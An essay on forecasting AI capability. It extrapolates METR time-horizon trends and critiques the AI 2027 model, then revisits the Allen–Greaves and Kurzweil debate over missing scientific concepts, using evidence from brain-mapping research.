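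METR published a new version on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The longer tasks have restored some room to measure stronger models. But the human times for these tasks are estimates, and paying several experts to spend a month each on the same task would be very expensive. The full title of METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

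### When AI might finish a month's work

A working month is about 167 hours. Suppose GPT-6 Astra's 50 per cent horizon is 40 hours, and start the clock in mid-September 2026, when its test results were appearing. The number of doublings left is

log₂(167/40) = 2.06

which takes 8 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 14 months if it doubles every seven. The table repeats the calculation from three earlier models, using each one's release date.

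| Starting point | Horizon | Doublings left | Date at four months | Date at seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 hour | 7.4 | August 2027 | June 2029 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 5.0 | July 2027 | October 2028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.8 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 40 hours | 2.1 | May 2027 | November 2027 |

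With the newest starting point, the two doubling times give dates six months apart, compared with 22 months when starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap is smaller because fewer doublings remain, and each one adds the difference between the two doubling times.

The date forecast with a four-month doubling time has moved by only three months since early 2025, while the date forecast with a seven-month doubling time has moved more than a year and a half earlier. We would expect this if the true doubling time is close to four months. Starting from Opus 4.6, doubling every four months predicts a horizon of 43 hours for mid-September, and doubling every seven months predicts 25 hours. The measured horizon was about 40 hours. This check is weaker than it looks, because the top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is twelve times the bottom and METR changed the tasks between the two measurements.

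If the starting horizon is wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the error is only 1.2 doublings, which moves the date by about five months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one.

### The same forecast at 80 per cent success

A system that fails half the time is of limited use when failures are harmful or hard to spot. Forecasting the length of task AI can finish at a higher success rate requires knowing the ratio of the 50 per cent horizon to the 80 per cent horizon, and that ratio has not been stable. It was 5.5 for GPT-5. For Opus 4.6, METR first estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of 14, before it corrected its modelling.

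If GPT-6 Astra's ratio is somewhere between those two, its 80 per cent horizon is about 3 to 7 hours.

| Success rate on a one-month task | Date at four months | Date at seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | May 2027 | November 2027 |
| 80%, if the horizon is now 7 hours | March 2028 | May 2029 |
| 80%, if the horizon is now 3 hours | August 2028 | February 2030 |

Requiring an 80 per cent success rate instead of 50 per cent delays the date by between ten months and more than two years. The choice of success rate therefore matters more here than the choice of doubling time. With GPT-5's β, the horizon at 99 per cent would be about 280 times shorter than at 50 per cent, so a system with a 40-hour horizon at 50 per cent would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of under nine minutes. Few tests cover that end of the curve, so the nine-minute figure is a rough guide at best.

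### How earlier forecasts did

METR's original extrapolation, in March 2025, was that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years. At the current pace, models will reach a one-month horizon well before then.

Other people expected faster progress in 2025 than they got. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by that August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Six months later, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours.

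On 14 January, Cotra published her forecast for the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent progress might have been faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra, by then working at METR, wrote that it was no longer very plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

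The work week that METR measured in November is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess. The year isn't over, and stronger models have come out since GPT-6 Astra, but doubling every four months from September gives only about 73 hours by 31 December. So her January median was too low, and her March correction was probably too high. She made that correction after a reading of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was above trend, since doubling every four months from Opus 4.5 would have given about 8. Cotra warned that she didn't take the 12 hours literally, and she doubted that METR would be able to build tasks long enough to measure the true figure at the end of the year.

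### The AI 2027 curve

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, came with a model for forecasting when the first "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The model's forecasters gave about 40 per cent probability to exponential growth in the time horizon and about as much to faster-than-exponential growth.

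In the faster version, the 80 per cent horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

so the horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029. A computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the model's code in June 2025 and objected that this date doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start. A horizon of one nanosecond would become infinite in the same month. When another reader started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for a superhuman coder still came out as mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

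The date depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. At 5 per cent, the curve reaches infinity in 90 months, and at 20 per cent it does so in less than two years. The forecasters used exactly 10 per cent in every simulation. Titotal thought they gave no good reason for that figure, or for choosing this curve over the many others that grow faster than an exponential.

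Titotal also disputed the supporting arguments. The forecasters had suggested that the true trend was speeding up because companies were releasing models sooner after training them. But a shrinking delay makes progress look faster in the public data than it is inside the companies. The forecasters had also argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Titotal doubted this for language models because they learn from examples, and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones.

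Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He accepted some of the points, agreed to drop the argument about release delays, and updated the model so that the 10 per cent could vary, but he still disagreed about the method. The best remaining argument for the model is that an AI able to do everything a person can would have an infinite horizon, so growth must eventually outrun any exponential. METR (2026) calls this a good argument but notes that the model is highly sensitive to exactly how the growth speeds up, on which there is little data. The argument also does not show when the growth will begin to speed up.

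The faster curve on the published chart reached four hours at 80 per cent success by the end of 2025. GPT-5 reached 25 minutes in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 about an hour in February 2026, so the curve was much too steep. The scenario has been more accurate on the speed of AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a METR investigation at Anthropic which found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (interval 1.3 to 3 times). Mowshowitz puts that several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

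### Tests with a ceiling

A time horizon has no upper limit, but scores on most AI tests can't exceed 100 per cent. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). An exponential through those two scores doubles every 3.3 months and gives a score of more than 1,200 per cent by September 2027. A straight line through them passes 100 per cent within two weeks of the second score. Once a model solves nearly every problem, the test can't show whether a better model is slightly or vastly better.

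The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to avoid the ceiling by combining many tests on one scale. It uses item response theory, a method from exam marking, in which the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the results of many models on overlapping tests. Once every new model passes a test, comparisons between new models depend on harder tests. Ability therefore has no fixed maximum, as long as people keep writing harder tests.

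Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the trend at about 14 points a year since September 2024. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, with 170 on mathematics and 164 on software, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November listed Astra at 169 and the new Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174. If the best score had risen 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150, it would have been about 168 by then, so Fable 5.2 is five or six months ahead of the trend.

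The meaning of those points is less clear. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree does for temperature. Without such a scale, claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall have no clear meaning. The index also has no level at which anything in particular is known to happen. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

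### What a time horizon leaves out

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The tasks behind the chart are self-contained, whereas most months-long work involves other people. None of the tasks involved an exchange with a person. METR has pointed out that it therefore can't say whether a system with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets the usual feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or could do the project entirely alone.

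Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train AI far more easily on such work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's attempts to test judgment instead. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

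Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap between tests and ordinary work is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that these agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference (running finished models). These results suggest a 50 per cent horizon of under three hours, whereas METR's tests give about 40 hours.

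Naam (2026) made the comparison at 80 per cent success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. His figures imply a horizon of about twelve minutes for OpenAI's research work and nine for Google's. He estimates that extrapolating METR's chart to the same models gives horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The 3 to 7 hours worked out above for GPT-6 Astra is 15 to 35 times OpenAI's twelve minutes, so the size of the gap doesn't depend much on his method.

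Part of the gap may come from real tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. If the ratio between tests and real work stays fixed, the forecast dates only have to be moved later. A thirteenfold gap at 50 per cent is 3.7 doublings, which would delay a month of real research work from May 2027 to August 2028 at the four-month rate, and from November 2027 to early 2030 at the seven-month rate. But Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, forecasting real work would require a separate trend, and four months of data is far too little to fit one.

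Cotra suspects that task length becomes less informative beyond a few weeks, because most year-long projects are bundles of shorter tasks. A system that consistently completed 80-hour tasks might then keep a project of any size moving by dividing it among copies of itself. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. She gives a possible example of work that can't be divided, in which a mathematician struggles with a hard conjecture for a year before the breakthrough. A time horizon is a poor guide to such work because nobody can predict how many hours it will take.

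## The argument that missing concepts slow progress

Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, argued that it is hard to predict when the science needed for a singularity will arrive, as with the mathematical breakthrough in Cotra's example. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, had funded a large institute for brain research, and Mark Greaves was a computer scientist who worked for him. Their article in *Technology Review* disputed Kurzweil's date of about 2045. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether it was near.

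### Three routes to the software

AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, later laid Allen and Greaves's argument out as premises and a conclusion in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015). Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. The software must come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch.
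3. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, which is unlikely because science advances irregularly and gets harder as it goes.
4. Copying a brain also requires knowing how its parts behave, and that knowledge isn't growing exponentially.
5. AI research is far from building a mind from scratch, and it isn't improving exponentially either.
6. Therefore human-level AI will not arrive by 2045.

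To illustrate the fourth premise, Allen and Greaves argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not let anyone simulate its flight, because the diagram leaves out how the parts work together. They also thought progress was irregular, with flashes of insight interrupting long stretches of slow laboratory work, and that major conceptual breakthroughs "don’t arrive when predicted". One of their examples was long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a connection between nerve cells after heavy use.

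The conclusion doesn't follow just from each route being unlikely, because the chance that at least one succeeds also depends on whether the routes share an obstacle. Suppose each has a one-in-five chance of succeeding by 2045. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. If they all succeed or fail together because they need the same missing theory, the chance stays at 20 per cent. Allen and Greaves believed something close to the second case, since they wrote that nobody could create the software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Their argument depends most on that claim, but AI developers have since got a long way without such an understanding.

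AI Impacts found the argument too qualitative to support a date. Knowing that progress is slow and that there is far to go isn't enough to predict whether the goal will be reached by 2045. That would require measuring the remaining distance and the speed of progress in the same units, and Allen and Greaves had neither measurement. Kurzweil didn't have them for the science of cognition either, so the criticism weakens his date as much as theirs. But "not by 2045" is also a dated forecast, so it needs the same evidence as a forecast of 2045.

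### The complexity brake

According to Kurzweil's law, each advance makes the next one easier. Allen and Greaves thought the opposite happens when scientists study natural systems. The deeper the researchers go, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. The closer they look at the brain, for example, the more variation they find between its circuits. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. They didn't think it would last for ever, because a brain has a finite number of neurons, but they expected it to determine the pace of progress for the foreseeable future.

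Both sides could be right, because tools can improve while the problems get harder. The pace of progress depends on which happens faster. If the world's research effort, counting better instruments and computers, doubles every two years, the number of discoveries will still depend on how quickly their difficulty rises.

| Effort needed for each new discovery | Number of discoveries |
|---|---|
| The same as for the last one | Doubles every two years |
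| Proportional to the number already made | Doubles every four years |
| Twice as much as for the last one | Rises by one every two years |

In the middle row, the total effort needed for n discoveries grows as n², so quadrupling the effort only doubles the discoveries. In the bottom row, the total grows as 2^n, so each doubling of effort yields one more discovery. If effort grows exponentially, rising difficulty can therefore slow progress but leave it exponential, with a longer doubling time. Progress becomes linear only if the difficulty also rises exponentially.

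Allen and Greaves's argument fits either of the lower two rows. The AI researcher François Chollet holds the view in the bottom one. In *The Singularity is not coming*, he says that progress in every field he knows has been roughly linear, typically since the field began. He complains that people who see exponential progress rely on bad measures such as the number of patents, which mostly tracks how many people work in a field. That is a good objection to counting patents, but his claim of linear progress also rests on an impression, and someone who counted discoveries differently could get a different shape.

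The table also assumes that the effort doubles. Faster computers help brain researchers analyse their recordings, but they do little to speed up an experiment in which an animal has to learn something over several weeks.

### Molecules in a gas

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later with *Kurzweil Responds* (2011). He complained that Allen and Greaves cited only his 2001 essay and ignored his 2005 book, which he had written to answer criticisms like theirs. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints the main points on both sides.

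Allen and Greaves said that the law of accelerating returns was not a physical law, and that laws of its kind "work until they don't". Kurzweil answered that they were confusing a single paradigm with the longer trend. He also compared technology to a gas. The laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of a whole gas very precisely, even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. Similarly, he argued, the overall trend in price and capacity is regular even though each project and contributor is unpredictable.

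The best reply to the claim that ideas don't arrive at a predictable rate is that irregularities average out over many contributions, and for some quantities this is correct. When n independent contributions of similar size add up, the random variation is roughly 1/√n of the total. A few litres of air contain about 10^23 molecules, so the random variation is a few trillionths of the total.

Technological progress combines far fewer advances than a gas has molecules. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the yearly noise in transistor prices was nearly half as large as the yearly improvement, which is what about four equal and independent advances a year would produce. For solar modules, the noise was larger than the improvement, which corresponds to about one advance every two years. Some of the noise came from other sources, such as swings in demand, so the true number of advances was surely higher.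 Still, the combined progress is regular enough for a rough ten-year forecast, though much less regular than a gas.

The contributions may not be independent, either. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, raised this possibility a decade before Allen and Greaves. His *Postscript Re* (2000) described the history of science as long quiet periods broken by bursts of discovery. In his view, physics had a burst around 1900 and physicists were still looking for the next, while biology was in the middle of one. If a single idea opens a whole field to hundreds of researchers, their discoveries cluster in the same period and then taper off together. Adding researchers to the field then smooths the total much less than the square-root rule suggests.

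Lanier also doubted that a smooth trend must continue. He argued that dinosaurs probably grew at an accelerating rate during their arms race, and that extrapolating from this could have predicted descendants as big as the universe. He also recalled that movements for social rights followed one another so fast in the 1960s that a chart would have predicted a moral singularity in about 1969. Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that a bigger animal isn't always better off, whereas cheaper computing always has an advantage. That distinction is fair and explains why people keep looking for improvements, but it doesn't show that they will find them. The blogger who reprinted the 2011 exchange thought Kurzweil was assuming that all future problems would be solved because past ones had been.

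Another difficulty with the gas analogy concerns what one wants to predict. Thermodynamics can be used to predict the pressure on the wall of a container, but not when a particular molecule will hit a particular spot. The price of computing is like the pressure because it reflects the combined effect of all improvements. If a new way of printing circuits is late, a better chip design can make up for it.

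A machine that needs every one of its parts can't be built until the last one is invented. If it depends on twenty inventions, and nineteen arrive on time but the last is thirty years late, the machine will be thirty years late even though the average delay is a year and a half.

Averaging over many projects works when the projects can substitute for one another. If ten groups try ten unrelated approaches, each with a 5 per cent chance of success in a given year, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will succeed that year. If all ten lack the same idea, they may do no better than one group. When Kurzweil predicted that computing would keep getting cheaper, he could point to several competing successors to the flat chip. Allen and Greaves thought a theory of cognition had no substitute, and the regular fall in computer prices is no evidence against that.

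### Whether copying the brain avoids the problem

Kurzweil answered that the brain is much simpler than it looks. He took Allen and Greaves to be saying that every circuit is unique and must be studied separately, and he called this impossible because the brain's design has to fit into the genome.

The brain has around 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections. Naming the neuron at the far end of one connection takes about 37 bits, so a full wiring list would take up some 460 trillion bytes. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, and in 2001 Kurzweil estimated that only 23 million remained after removing the repeats. The wiring list is about 20 million times larger than that. The genome must therefore specify patterns that the brain uses repeatedly, while chance and experience determine the details. In 2011 Kurzweil estimated that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, contains around a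 billion repeated pattern recognisers.

The genome's size limits how long the brain's design can be, so scientists would not have to work out 10^14 connections one by one. But a short design can still be hard to find. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, yet astronomers had been watching the planets for thousands of years before he wrote it. Turning the genome into a brain also depends heavily on the living cell that reads it. Kurzweil conceded that this translation is "not straightforward".

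William Newman, commenting on an essay of Aaronson's discussed below, used the same idea to make a forecast. Judging by the number of genes involved, he thought a system that learns as well as a baby would be no more complicated to design than the Unix operating system or the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. Both arrived within about a decade of affordable hardware, so he allowed a decade for AI as well. He admitted that some ideas had taken much longer, including the analysis of whether planetary orbits are stable, which took centuries. One weakness of his comparison, which he didn't mention, is that the designers of Unix knew what each part was supposed to do, while Allen and Greaves said that this knowledge was missing for the brain.

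Kurzweil also denied that he wanted to simulate a brain from the bottom up without understanding it. He expected researchers to learn how each type of neuron works and how the larger modules connect, and then use the methods they found to build AI. This is a larger concession than it seems, because it makes his date depend on how fast researchers make discoveries about the brain, and not only on scanner resolution, which has a trend.

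Kurzweil did offer some evidence about that rate. By 2001 the engineer Lloyd Watts had modelled more than a dozen of the brain regions involved in hearing, and his software could pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil expected detailed models of all the several hundred regions within thirty years. He compared doubters to the early critics of the genome project and called their attitude "engineer's pessimism". Biologists, however, already had a method that worked on any stretch of DNA and only had to make it faster. A model of hearing doesn't provide a method for modelling the regions involved in planning or language, so the number of regions modelled doesn't show how much of the work is done.

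The economist Robin Hanson thinks whole brain emulation offers a way round the missing theory. Engineers would scan one brain in great detail, work out how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the resulting model on a computer, without knowing how the brain as a whole thinks. In *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, Hanson (2011) noted that Kurzweil and his critics both reject this approach. Hanson considers himself a pessimist about understanding how the brain is organised, and he sees that as a reason to expect emulation to come first.

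The writer Tim Lee objected that one computer can imitate another only because people designed both. A designed machine has a specification that lists which details matter, and nobody has one for the brain. Hanson answered in *Signal Mappers Decouple* that brains keep working after a knock on the head or a dose of an unusual chemical, so most of their physical details can't matter much. That is a good argument that a simplified copy is possible, but it doesn't show which simplification works, and Hanson agrees that nobody knows how many features of each cell a copy would need. Even so, his approach replaces a question about unknown theories with one researchers can investigate cell by cell.

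### Faster algorithms and new abilities

The remaining route is to build intelligence without copying the brain. Lanier objected that computers get bigger and faster without computer science improving at the same rate. More generally, he denied that fundamental intellectual achievement is inexorably speeding up.

Kurzweil answered with figures about software. In 1985, a $5,000 speech-recognition program recognized 1,000 words and required a pause after each one. By 2001, a $50 program recognized 100,000 words and could handle continuous speech. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. He based this on his own small teams, which did in a few months what had once taken a dozen people a year.

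The six-year doubling time gives a little over a threefold gain in programmer productivity in ten years, while his one-year doubling time for hardware gives a thousandfold gain. By around 2030, when he expected the software of human intelligence to be ready, programmers would be about 28 times as productive as in 2001. Nobody knows whether that is enough, and if the obstacle is a missing idea, higher productivity may only help programmers carry out a mistaken approach more quickly.

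In 2011 he had a more impressive number. It came from *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report to the US president by his council of scientific advisers. Martin Grötschel, a German expert on optimisation, had looked at a production-planning problem of the kind that factories solve to make the best use of limited labour and materials. With the computers and methods of 1988 it would have taken 82 years. In 2003 it took about a minute, which is 43 million times faster. As *Big Problems With Big Iron* (2011), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, explains, the gains from hardware and from algorithms multiply:

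1,000 × 43,000 = 43 million

The first factor comes from faster processors and the second from better algorithms. Over fifteen years, the processors doubled in speed every eighteen months on average, and the algorithms every twelve.

This shows that software improves as well as hardware. But it is only one problem, and it probably overstates the typical gain, because better algorithms tend to help most on large problems. If one method's work grows with the cube of the problem's size and another's with the square, the second is 100 times faster at size 100 and 10,000 times faster at size 10,000.

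More importantly, the software of 1988 would have found the right answer after running for 82 years. Mathematicians had known a working method for such problems since the 1940s. Allen and Greaves, by contrast, objected that nobody had a program that would think like a person, however long it ran.

A gain in speed can amount to a new ability. A factory can't use an answer that takes 82 years to compute, so in practice the faster algorithms let planners do something they never could before. Chess programs beat the world champion largely by doing more of what they already did. Whether a gain in speed can do the same for general intelligence depends on whether some slow method for it already exists, and the two sides disagreed about that in 2011.

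However, *Designing a Digital Future* also endorses the warning of Frederick Brooks, a leading software engineer, that no single development promises even a tenfold improvement in programming productivity within a decade. Kurzweil's own six-year doubling time implies about a threefold improvement per decade, well within that limit.

### Aaronson's mountain

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, based his doubts about the singularity on how hard problems look to the people working on them. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), he gave five reasons for not spending his life worrying about it. The most important was that researchers still can't answer vastly easier questions, which they will probably have to answer first.

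He said the same reason kept him from working on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Theorists in his field are used to stating a problem clearly and knowing exactly what would count as a solution, but having no idea how to find one. They learn to hedge when someone asks how long it will take. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but for centuries even the best of them could not see how to do it. He described Newton and Gauss as having made only a little progress toward a proof.

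Aaronson's second reason was that the further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong one. He also thought a field can make exciting progress without being on track to reach its ultimate aim within anyone's lifetime. When pressed to guess, he said human-level AI looked like "a slog of many more centuries or millennia".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting under the essay, agreed that fundamental breakthroughs are very hard to time and that Moore's law is no use for predicting when AI will arrive. But he argued that this uncertainty undermines forecasts that AI is far away as well as forecasts that it is near. A problem feels hard to anyone who doesn't know the solution, and it is easy to mistake that feeling for knowledge that the solution is distant. Astronomers understand how stars form well enough to rule out a clever shortcut, but nobody understood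 intelligence well enough to rule one out there.

Aaronson replied that he claimed no special knowledge and was only making the kind of probabilistic guess that everyone has to make. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, objected that people had reached hardly any goal through centuries of hard work with steady progress along the way, and none through millennia of it. Aaronson then restored a caveat from his first draft about "black swans", meaning surprises that change the terms of the question, and said it was far from safe to assume there would be none. With that caveat the estimate conveys very little, because the climbers he described were waiting for a surprising discovery.

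Yudkowsky had also claimed that flight and atomic energy still looked fifty years off or impossible when they were five years away. Aaronson disputed this for atomic energy, since the physicists of the 1930s worked out fairly quickly what a bomb would take. The dates give both of them some support. Chemists and physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the first reactor ran four years later. Once they knew about fission they could calculate the rest, but they couldn't have done so a year before the discovery.

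Hanson (2008), in *Aaronson on Singularity*, disagreed with the essay on different grounds. He agreed that writing an AI by hand looked very hard and far off, but expected brain emulation within half a century or so. He thought that study could greatly reduce people's ignorance about the future, and that most academics avoided the subject because it seemed silly to them. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the website of a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, partly supports him. Scientists have described many inventions decades or centuries before anyone built them, in cases where they could reason from known principles. Such reasoning can show that something is possible, and sometimes what it would require, but it gives a date only if the remaining work is of a familiar kind.

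Aaronson suspected that his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether AI has a single key. He thought AI was more like cancer, a problem with "a million little keys" that open doors with more keys behind them. The difference matters a great deal for forecasting, but the need for many keys doesn't support scepticism in the way a sceptic might hope.

Suppose AI needs one discovery, which takes 100 years on average and is equally likely to come at any moment. The chance that it comes within the first ten years is almost 10 per cent, and the chance that it takes more than a century is 37 per cent. If AI instead needs a hundred discoveries, one after another, each taking a year on average, the average total is still 100 years. But the actual total typically differs from that by only about ten years, and there is practically no chance of finishing in the first decade. With a million small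 discoveries, the total would be even more predictable, as in Kurzweil's gas analogy.

A weakness of this argument is that nobody knew how many concepts were missing, or how long each would take to find. Someone who believes progress comes in many small steps can at least count the steps researchers have taken and look for a trend, as extrapolators do. A sceptic who believes one major idea is missing has a much stronger case against any particular date, but has to allow that someone could find the idea next year.

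## Checking whether a claimed bottleneck is real

Sceptics can be right that an idea is missing and still be wrong that anyone has to wait for it. Before a forecaster adds decades for a breakthrough, it is worth putting four questions to the claim:

1. Does every route to the goal pass through the missing idea?
2. Can computing power, data or search stand in for it?
3. Has the trend already passed obstacles that people described in the same way?
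4. What observation, by what date, would show that the claim is wrong?

Steam power shows why the first question matters. Thomas Newcomen's engines pumped water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot analyzed how much work an engine can get from heat. A forecaster in 1700 could have correctly noted that a theory of heat was missing, but would have been wrong to conclude that engines had to wait for one.

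Search means trying many possibilities and keeping what works, which is how evolution produced the brain without any concept of one. It works best when each attempt takes little time or money and the result is easy to check. A chess program can play millions of games in a day, but a fusion team may get one new reactor in a decade.

The third question is about the critics' track record. In the 1980s many chip engineers expected that circuits would soon be too small to print with light, but manufacturers have kept printing smaller ones with light ever since. Repeated successes like this are a reason to discount the next warning, provided the next obstacle is of the same kind. For example, breaking the sound barrier in 1947 did not show whether passengers would pay for supersonic tickets.

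The fourth question needs an observation that the two sides predict differently, because a result they both considered equally likely wouldn't change the probability that the bottleneck is real. Suppose a forecaster puts that probability at 50 per cent, and thinks some ability has a 10 per cent chance of appearing by 2028 if the bottleneck is real and a 50 per cent chance if it isn't. If the ability appears by then, the probability that the bottleneck was real drops to 17 per cent. If it doesn't, the probability rises only to 64 per cent, because the ability was fairly likely not to appear either way.

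### Wiring diagrams of the brain

Allen and Greaves argued mainly about the brain, and one part of brain science, connectome mapping, now has a measurable trend. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses, or contact points, between them.

| Year | What researchers mapped | Size | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Whole nervous system of a roundworm | 302 neurons | about 7,000 |
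| 2023 | Brain of a fruit fly larva | 3,016 neurons | 548,000 |
| 2024 | Brain of an adult female fruit fly | 139,000 neurons | over 50 million |
| 2025 | One cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex | 200,000 cells | 523 million |

Also in 2025, researchers released the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with about 166,000 neurons.

The number of synapses in the largest map grew 75,000-fold from the worm to the mouse, or sixteen doublings in 39 years. According to *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena* (2024), a human brain has on the order of 10^15 synapses. That is another 21 doublings from the mouse sample, so at 2.4 years per doubling, a human map would be finished around 2075. This extrapolation relies on only two data points, with all the weaknesses of Nordmann's example, and there was hardly any progress in the first thirty years. Still, it does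 not support Kurzweil's expectation of detailed models of every brain region by about 2031.

Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years, but nobody has yet used it to simulate the animal's full range of behaviour. A volunteer project called OpenWorm has been trying to build a virtual worm from it since 2011. The diagram shows the contacts between neurons, but not how strong each one is or whether it excites or quiets the next neuron. Neurons also release chemicals that act on others they don't touch. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton activated the worm's neurons one at a time and found that the other neurons' responses often differed from what the wiring would suggest.

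Simulating the fly's brain has gone better. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated nearly the whole adult brain with very crude neurons, which add up their inputs and fire when the total is high enough. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model predicted which neurons control feeding, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of its predictions. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues simulated the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They kept the measured wiring and used machine learning to find values for the neurons' unknown properties that made the network good at detecting motion. The activity of the simulated neurons then agreed with the findings of 26 earlier studies. In this case computing made up for the missing measurements of the neurons, though only in a system whose task was already known.

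The same project also recorded some 75,000 neurons in the mouse while it watched videos. A neural network trained on such recordings can predict the responses to new videos, which is useful for planning experiments, but it doesn't explain how the cortex recognises anything.

### A chip with a complete wiring diagram

Some neuroscientists hope that enough data will eventually yield the explanation too. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this on a system people already understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had stripped the casing from a virtually identical chip, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors. With that map, they could simulate the chip well enough to play *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording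 treated the three games as the chip's behaviour and analysed the chip as if it were a brain.

One standard method is to damage a part and see what stops working. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 were necessary for only one game, so a careless researcher could have concluded that a transistor was specific to *Donkey Kong*. These transistors do simple jobs, such as adding two digits, that only one game happened to use. An algorithm for sorting neurons into types by their connections found several types of transistor, but the chip has only one physical type. None of these results came close to the explanation that engineering students learn, in which the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and changes a number in a register.

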